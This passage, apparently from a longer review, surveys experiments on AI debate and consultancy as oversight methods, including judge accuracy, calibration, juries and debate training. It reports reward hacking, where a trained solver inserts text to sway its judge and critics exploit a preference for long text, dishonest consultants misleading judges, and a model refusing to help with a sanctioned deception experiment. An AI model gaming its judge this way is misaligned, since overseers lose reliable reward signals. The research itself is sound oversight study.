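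In the actual experiments, judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by consultants who had chosen the right answer and by those who had chosen the wrong one. Judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on the reading tasks was higher in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

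Which protocol is better depends on how much worse it is to accept an error than to reject a correct answer. If developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, every accepted error trains the model to repeat it, so the researchers think open debate is less likely to amplify a model's mistakes. This comparison requires an answer key, because only the key can show whether a judge accepted an error or rejected a correct answer.

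### Stronger debaters and misread questions

Khan's team found on QuALITY that more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues checked this with five debaters of different strengths, each giving a single opening argument. All five were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On the reading tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill, and judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. On the closed questions, the advantage showed no clear trend, and both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. A judge who can see the whole question probably depends less on the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Khan's finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

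They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about PrOntoQA logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made the logical error itself, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

The other twelve were TruthfulQA questions. Six of them were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. The experimenters could count those verdicts as errors because the answer key fixed which interpretation was intended. A debater in the hospital dispute could likewise choose whichever of the two meanings of "chance of survival" suited its side. But that dispute has no answer key to fix the intended meaning, and the disagreement may be mostly about which meaning to use.

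### Why the pilots with non-programmers ended

A team at New York University tried to create a large gap in ability with human judges. The five judges could not program, and all had worked on Khan's experiments. They saw a short program, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, and the judges could question the models and search the web.

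The team dropped the project because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programs. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world", so the answer was 0. The consultant defending the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. One judge noticed that the consultant kept falling back on such language whenever she asked for evidence. Another judge worked through the program by hand.

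For the second pilot, the team used harder programs and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help whenever the prompt hinted at lying, so they removed those instructions. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program's run. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, such as a consultant's claim that 14 was less than 5. The honest side also made too many mistakes on these harder programs.

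Judges did so well in consultancy that the team thought the test was invalid. The team wanted to know whether debate protects people from an expert who can fool them, but the experts in this test couldn't fool the judges, so the team did not count the result as evidence against debate.

Moral questions may avoid this problem. A model can argue that the younger patient should get the bed, or that age shouldn't count, without inventing facts or defending an absurdity, so experimenters could probably get competent arguments on both sides. But the New York University team discovered that their setup had failed by checking how often a dishonest consultant fooled the judge, and that check requires an answer key.

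### A critic that may agree

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported mostly negative results for debate on coding and reasoning tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, did as well as or better than either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and debate strengthened this tendency.

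The researchers partly blamed the answer key. Some of their questions came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks in which a program counts as correct if it passes certain tests. On these tasks, judges accepted 90% of the incorrect programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. An automated review then found faults in 57% of the tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. The researchers attribute the 90% figure to such faults, and they argue that a faulty key damages debate more than consultancy because debate rewards a critic for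 exploiting the fault.

For their next experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose tasks with cleaner answer keys. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used 976 competitive-programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell matches.

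They also changed the protocol. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Both sides can win, and neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

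### Scoring verdicts with macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy flatters a judge who always says the same thing. To calculate it, they treat "correct" and "incorrect" as two separate categories of solution. For each category they compute an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the category "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two categories' F1 scores, so both count equally no matter how many solutions each contains.

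If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them has 70% accuracy. The judge's F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones has 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in hundredths, with a 95% confidence interval. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict. Numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

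| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
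| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. These errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while the share that rejected a correct solution barely changed.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the consultancy baseline. For code, the researchers instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. With simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which the researchers treat as the more reliable figure. When they replaced the judge with one as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 and no longer significant. Macro-F1 after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the gain shrank because judges did better in consultancy.

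### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions, and they think debate needs both.

For debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The test compared the macro-F1 of the critic's agreements and disagreements with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the proposed solution. The critic scored higher in the three pairings where debate helped and about the same as the judge in the other two. Whether the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them did not predict where debate would help, because this was true in all five pairings.

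The judge must also check the critic's objections instead of summarising them as one side's opinion. In one problem, the program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For three nodes that is 5, so the program wrongly accepted 3 and 4. A judge without a critic reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge then worked through a small case of its own. It asked for a total of 3, got a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

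On another problem, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Gpt-oss-20B checked solutions in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. It seems to have done less of its own checking because a critic's opinion was available.

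Rebuttals gave no measurable gain. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help either. One independent objection was enough, so the experiment is better evidence for criticism than for the extended exchanges in the original debate proposal. But it measured only the accuracy of verdicts, and the researchers say rebuttals might still be useful in training.

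They also warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but can't establish a law. The two unsuccessful pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether a careful judge would gain from a critic no better than itself. The ARC puzzles were also much harder than the code problems, so it is difficult to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the work that also covers mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. Irving and Askell had guessed at such a threshold in 2019. The new results are consistent with a threshold but don't establish where it is.

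### When the ability gap grows

Developers would most need debate when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how widening this gap affects several kinds of oversight. For debate, they took 20 questions from each of QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA and paired models of varying ability as judges and debaters. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater, then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

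On three of the four question sets, generally stronger models were better judges but, as debaters, no better at winning against the judge. On BoolQ, both ratings mostly changed little with general ability. The researchers find the pattern on the first three sets promising because it suggests that an able judge may cope with very persuasive debaters.

At a gap of 400 rating points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The researchers estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at that gap, compared with 9% to 14% for the three other kinds of oversight they studied. But a judge who guesses at random in a debate is right 50% of the time, while random players in the other games almost never win, so debate's advantage comes almost entirely from having only two answers to choose from. The models they tested spanned only 274 points, so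 the 400-point figure extends their fitted lines beyond any gap they observed.

This is consistent with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is much more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured the gain over consultancy, while Engels and colleagues estimated how often the judge gets the answer right. A weaker judge has more to gain from a critic, until it is too weak to follow the critic's argument.

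### The two conditions on a moral question

Elasky and colleagues tested whether the critic was better than the judge by comparing both with hidden tests and exact grids. Nobody can do this for a moral claim such as that the younger patient should get the bed. An experimenter could count how often the critic and the judge disagree, but not how often the critic is right. She could test the critic on code and assume that its skill carries over to ethics, but that is a large assumption. The researchers don't assume this even for judging research proposals, and leave that question to future work.

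It is easier to study whether the judge checks the critic's claims, because the checking is visible in the transcript. Suppose the proposer argues that the bed should go to whoever has more years of life to lose. The critic objects that this principle would also favour a 34-year-old over a 35-year-old, and women over men, since women live longer on average. A doctor who checks the objection works out whether the principle implies this and then whether she can accept it, while one who only summarises the debate writes that one side raised concerns about fairness. A reader could tell the two verdicts apart without having a view on who should get the bed.

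The researchers had Claude Opus review the transcripts with a questionnaire, and no human checked how reliable its reviews were. The published checking rates still depended on the answer key, because they cover only the verdicts that the key marked as correct. A researcher studying moral debates could score every transcript, but would not know whether the checking led to better verdicts.

Checking can also go wrong. In one code debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug it had imagined. A line in the program prevented the error the judge described, and the program passed all ten of its hidden tests. If the doctor misjudged what the age principle implies, a careful reader could also catch the mistake by following her reasoning. But no test could show whether she gave too much or too little weight to years of life.

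## Factual disputes on which judges already hold a view

A judge who has never heard of Syme has no reason to prefer one account of his motives over another, but most people come to a moral question with an opinion. The doctor in the hospital dispute very probably has one about age. People also hold on to their opinions in some factual disputes, such as whether masks work against COVID-19, but experts can document the answers to these. Of the experiments on questions with known answers, those on such disputes come closest to moral disagreement.

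### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges who disagreed before any debate began. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

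The judges assessed claims from Check-COVID, a dataset whose labels come from experts who compared each claim with journal articles. The researchers kept 121 claims that a non-expert could plausibly believe or doubt. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The claim is true, but someone with the mainstream belief that masks work could easily reject it.

GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Sessions lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The debaters could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, some accurate and some containing misinformation, but the judge couldn't open them. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after each session. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

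| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the gaps between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points in accuracy from debate itself. The gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. The gap for mainstream judges was large mainly because consultants misled them. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched to the wrong answer 60% of the time.

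Two features of the experiment favoured debate. The judges did the consultancies first, so they had more practice when they judged debates. The researchers also chose only 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started only about two points higher than the consultancy judges, so they were not much better informed, but careful reasoners may gain more from hearing arguments even with the same initial knowledge.

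The judges' general views, for which they were recruited, also made little difference to their accuracy before the debates. Sceptics judged 62% of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64%. So the experiment shows that debate can help people who distrust vaccines, but not that it can overcome a worldview that leads people to wrong answers.

Judges' confidence in their particular answer seems to have mattered more. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with confidence below 40 out of 100, but only 33% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of those above 70, though the difference from debate was not significant.

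### Model judges with borrowed biographies

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o judges without a profile. The researchers think judges with human-like profiles could help supervise advanced AI systems.

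But a model that imitates a person well should also make that person's mistakes. After debates, the model judges with profiles agreed with the human judges on 66% of verdicts. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time:

agreement = 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 0.61

The profiles therefore reproduced little of how these people judged. They did make GPT-4o more accurate, and it isn't clear why.

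The researchers extended the experiment to climate change with model judges only, so it did not test people who hold strong views on the climate. Because about four-fifths of the 184 claims were true, a judge who called every claim true would be right about 80% of the time. The model judges became more accurate after hearing a correct consultant and much less accurate after hearing an incorrect one. Their accuracy was steadier after debates, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first.

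### Ten technologies that few people know well

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues point out that the subjects on which people have the strongest views, such as politically polarised ones, often lack a clear answer key. They wanted one, so they chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each.

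Each topic also had a true and a false general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the false statement was that nobody has built one that flies reliably. A judge who believes this will probably believe the false specific statement that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up because it wasn't viable. The true specific statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.

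The study had 507 human judges in five conditions, and each judge saw only one debate or consultancy. Judges first chose between the two general statements and then between the two specific ones. In the main debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the specific statements again. The researchers aimed for about half the judges in each condition to start with the wrong general belief. When one group was too large, they discarded some of its responses at random.

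In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched to the correct answer and 4 switched away from it. The p-value, the probability of a change at least this large by chance alone, was 0.028 after correction for the number of tests. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Guessing would make a judge right half the time, so the debate judges started well below chance. The researchers balanced the judges' general beliefs across conditions, but not their accuracy on the specific statements. Among judges with the wrong general belief, those in the main debate condition were right only 20% of the time beforehand, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four conditions. This was probably bad luck in which judges ended up in which condition, and it left more room for debate to improve accuracy.

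The final accuracy is also less impressive than the gain. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from coin flips. Accuracy after debate and after consultancy differed by about nine points, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The 19 switches toward the correct answer, against 4 away from it, are good evidence that debate moved these judges in the right direction. But the group was unusually mistaken at the start and may have finished no better than coin flips.

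The researchers also say that the benefit appears to transfer to related questions. They asked 89 other judges about one specific pair before the debate and a different pair on the same topic after it. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, and they infer transfer because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). Even without the correction, coin flips would land at least that far from 50% about one time in seven. The confidence interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to show that they had the same effect. Transfer is still possible, but this experiment provides almost no evidence for it.

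The answer key has weaknesses too. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the ten fields checked them. For example, the researchers count as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might reject this because surgeons can't yet transplant a printed kidney, and the experiment would mark her wrong.

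Model judges gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading a debate and 79.0% afterwards, a drop that was not quite significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. These models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers also ran versions in which the judge's instructions included either the true or the false general belief. Among judges given the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

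It's hard to know what those last results mean for people, because the instructions told each judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model may have followed one instruction more than the other. Smaller models were also affected by the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

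### Confidence and calibration

Judges are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Good calibration would help in training because developers could discard the verdicts that judges were unsure about. A common measure of it is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to her verdict being right, and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

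In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Consultancy judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time, and debate judges did only slightly better than that. Both groups were overconfident when they said they were more than 80% sure.

The study of technical topics found a similar difference. Consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. After debates, more confident verdicts were also more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled several groups of judges, who were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Khan's team had found the same pattern with the hidden stories, where confident verdicts were right 94%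 of the time.

A judge's prior belief can also come from the AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. People who know this may accept the model's answer and then look for reasons to support it. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

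Seeing both arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and more accurate than other participants when that answer was wrong. But it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't and 75% for the model on its own. The arguments also worsened the Brier score, from 0.329 to 0.376. The researchers' explanation is that the other participants trusted the model more, which helped them because it was usually right.

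In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 such questions online, for about 20 minutes a question, after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than if they had accepted its answers. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

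Both experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell people truthfully that the model was usually right. A user who asks a chatbot which of two patients, the younger or the older, should get a hospital bed may defer to it in the same way, but nobody can measure how often it is right about such questions.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of individual judges' prejudice by combining the answers of small groups. Their simplest method was to take the majority answer. After collecting the data, they sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

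Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy in the study for human judges, but only by a small margin. It was right for 47 of the 72 groups, and ordinary voting for 45. Most of the gain came from the debate itself. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with this probability:

group accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to 35%. Voting makes a group worse when its members are usually wrong. In the study, weighted voting after debate was right for 86.1% of the groups in which most judges had started with the true general belief, and for 44.4% of the groups in which most had started with the false one. As with the repeated votes in Khan's study, voting can't remove a systematic error that the voters share.

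Discussion among the judges after the debate did not measurably improve their accuracy. In groups of people, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The researchers could control the panels more closely when all the judges were models. They gave some judges the true general belief and the rest the false one, so that one side outnumbered the other by one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%.

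Minority judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. In these uniform panels of three, those with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

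Judges in the minority tended to give way, whether or not they were right. The evidence that correct and mistaken minority judges behaved differently is weaker. The gap between them in panels of three was not significant after correction, and it reversed in panels that mixed different models, each with a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The effect of mixing was statistically clear only in the panels of seven, and the researchers can't tell whether the models or the profiles caused it.

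This would be a serious problem for a hospital ethics committee made up of copies of one model. If two copies thought age should count and one didn't, the dissenting copy would be the most likely to change its mind, so the committee's final agreement would be little evidence of who had the better argument.

### Moving judges and correcting them

A debate can move judges away from their prior beliefs without moving them towards the truth. Let c be the share of judges who switch from the wrong answer to the right one, and h the share who switch from right to wrong. Then:

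share who change their answer = c + h

change in accuracy = c − h

The next table applies this to the two studies whose human judges held prior beliefs. Some of the COVID-19 figures are calculated from those the paper reports. All figures in the table are percentages of the sessions or judges in each row.

| Judges and protocol | Changed answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
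|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream, debate | 24.1 | 15.5 | 8.6 | +6.9 |
| COVID-19, mainstream, consultancy | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.9 | −7.5 |
| COVID-19, sceptical, debate | 28.2 | 17.6 | 10.6 | +7.0 |
| COVID-19, sceptical, consultancy | 34.8 | 19.9 | 14.9 | +5.0 |
| Technical topics, debate | 25.0 | 20.7 | 4.3 | +16.3 |
| Technical topics, consultancy | 42.5 | 20.0 | 22.5 | −2.5 |

Debate corrected about as many mistaken judges as consultancy did. Its advantage was that fewer of the judges who were already right switched to the wrong answer. This makes sense, since half of the consultants defended a wrong answer and nobody argued against them.

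Without an answer key, an experimenter could still count how many judges changed their answers, and in which direction, but she couldn't label either direction as correct. In the table, consultancy changed more minds than debate in all three comparisons. If she took changed minds as a sign that judges were overcoming their prejudices, she would choose consultancy, which gave worse results every time. If she preferred stable verdicts, she would choose debate, which was the better choice here. But a protocol that never changed anyone's mind would score even higher on stability, even though it corrected no mistakes.

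Measurements of judges' confidence have the same limitation. Without an answer key, the experimenter could see that consultancy made judges much more confident, but not that the extra confidence was misplaced. She could not calculate a Brier score or check whether confident verdicts were more often correct.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that subjective questions could show whether debate shifts judges' beliefs, but that a shift would not necessarily mean better judgement. An earlier study by the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions and measured the debaters' persuasiveness instead of the judges' accuracy.

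Suppose 100 doctors say whether age should count in deciding who gets the intensive-care bed, then read a debate and answer again. Fifteen switch from yes to no, and nine switch from no to yes. These numbers are close to the percentages of mainstream judges who switched each way after reading debates about COVID-19, where accuracy rose by about seven points overall. The same switches would make the doctors more accurate if age should not count and less accurate if it should.

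## Debaters trained to win the judge's verdict

Most debate experiments use finished models as debaters, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training them. After each debate, training makes the winner's statements more likely and the loser's less likely, so over thousands of questions the model learns to say whatever wins.

Training debaters to win the judge's verdict does not require an answer key, because the verdict itself is the training signal. Researchers need a separate check to find out whether this training also improves the model's answers. On reading or mathematics questions, they can use the answer key.

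The check matters because a model can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for longer arguments. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the model's reward while its answers get no better or get worse.

In an experiment reported in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan rewarded each debater according to how much higher the judge scored its answer than the opponent's. He trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time, so the answer key indirectly shaped the debaters' rewards. Stronger debaters made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy, so its improvement during training seems to have come from training the judge rather than the debaters.

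### Self-play on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human judges' verdicts instead of the answer key. They used hard QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 debate and consultancy transcripts from Michael's and Khan's experiments, and estimated that about one in ten of the human verdicts may have been wrong. The answer key still had a slight influence, since Michael's judges had seen the correct answer after each debate.

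They did this because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. It was also overconfident, which mattered because the training signal depended on its confidence.

The debater was a small version of Meta's Llama 3. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, and then trained by self-play:

1. The model debates a copy of itself for two turns. One side is the target of the training.
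2. Each time the target speaks, it writes two versions of its speech. Two versions of the first speech, each with two versions of the second, make four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer. A second speech gets the score of its one debate, and a first speech gets the average of its two.
4. The training compares the two versions of each speech and shifts the model towards the one with the higher score.

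The size of the shift depends on how much the two versions differed. If C₁ and C₂ are their scores, the training aims for the model to prefer the first version with this probability:

preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

If one version leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the model is trained to prefer the first with a probability of about 80%. If the scores are 62% and 60%, that probability is about 53%, so training barely changes the model. The formula uses the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

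After training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points, a gain that chance would produce less than one time in a million. Training consultants to persuade the same judge raised their success rate from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

Much of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 72% when it scored each answer's consultant separately and the researchers combined the scores. It was right 75% of the time when it read both consultants' cases together, and 77% after a debate. The researchers found little evidence that rebuttals influenced the judge's decisions.

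Having an opponent seems to have mattered more during training. In a one-turn debate, neither side can reply to the other, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the gap was statistically significant for all but the final consultant.

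The models' speeches suggest why. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. GPT-4o, which had not judged during training, then judged the speeches too. The win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

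The researchers used the answer key to give each question one right and one wrong answer and to measure the judge's accuracy. Without it, they would have seen both debaters and consultants become more persuasive. They could still have compared quotations and tried a second judge, but they could not have known that only the debaters were making the judge more accurate. The four-point gain is modest and covers one kind of question, and the researchers warn that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge.

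### Reward hacking on mathematics

The judge of a mathematical solution can see the whole argument, so a debater can't win just by finding a good quotation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model scoring the answers instead of people. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and quickly overtook the judge.

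They compared three kinds of reward:

- **Judge alone:** The model writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate:** A second copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge votes. The solver's reward is again the share of votes in favour, and the critic's is the share against.
- **Answer key:** The solver earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect signal.

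In the other two conditions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results, because they wanted to imitate tasks that have no key.

They defined reward hacking as a fall, during training, in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. To measure the match, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct scores 0.

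The careful judge in the macro-F1 example, who accepted 60 of 70 correct solutions and 10 of 30 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.52. Suppose the solver is no better at mathematics later in training but has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.25. A developer without the answer key would see only the rising reward.

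With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver's solutions increasingly contained text aimed at influencing the judge instead of solving the problem, and the judge's written evaluations became shorter and more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

The solver's peak accuracy on problems kept out of training was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone, compared with 77.3% when the key supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

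(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The two-point gain is uncertain. The researchers had three runs with the judge alone, four with debate, and one with the key, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the result is because they tested several solutions to the same problem. The more important result is probably that accuracy held up, because the researchers needed the key to find each peak, and a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training. But some of that stability may come from slower training, since they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter for debate.

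Debate also worked only after the researchers limited critics to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. But a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

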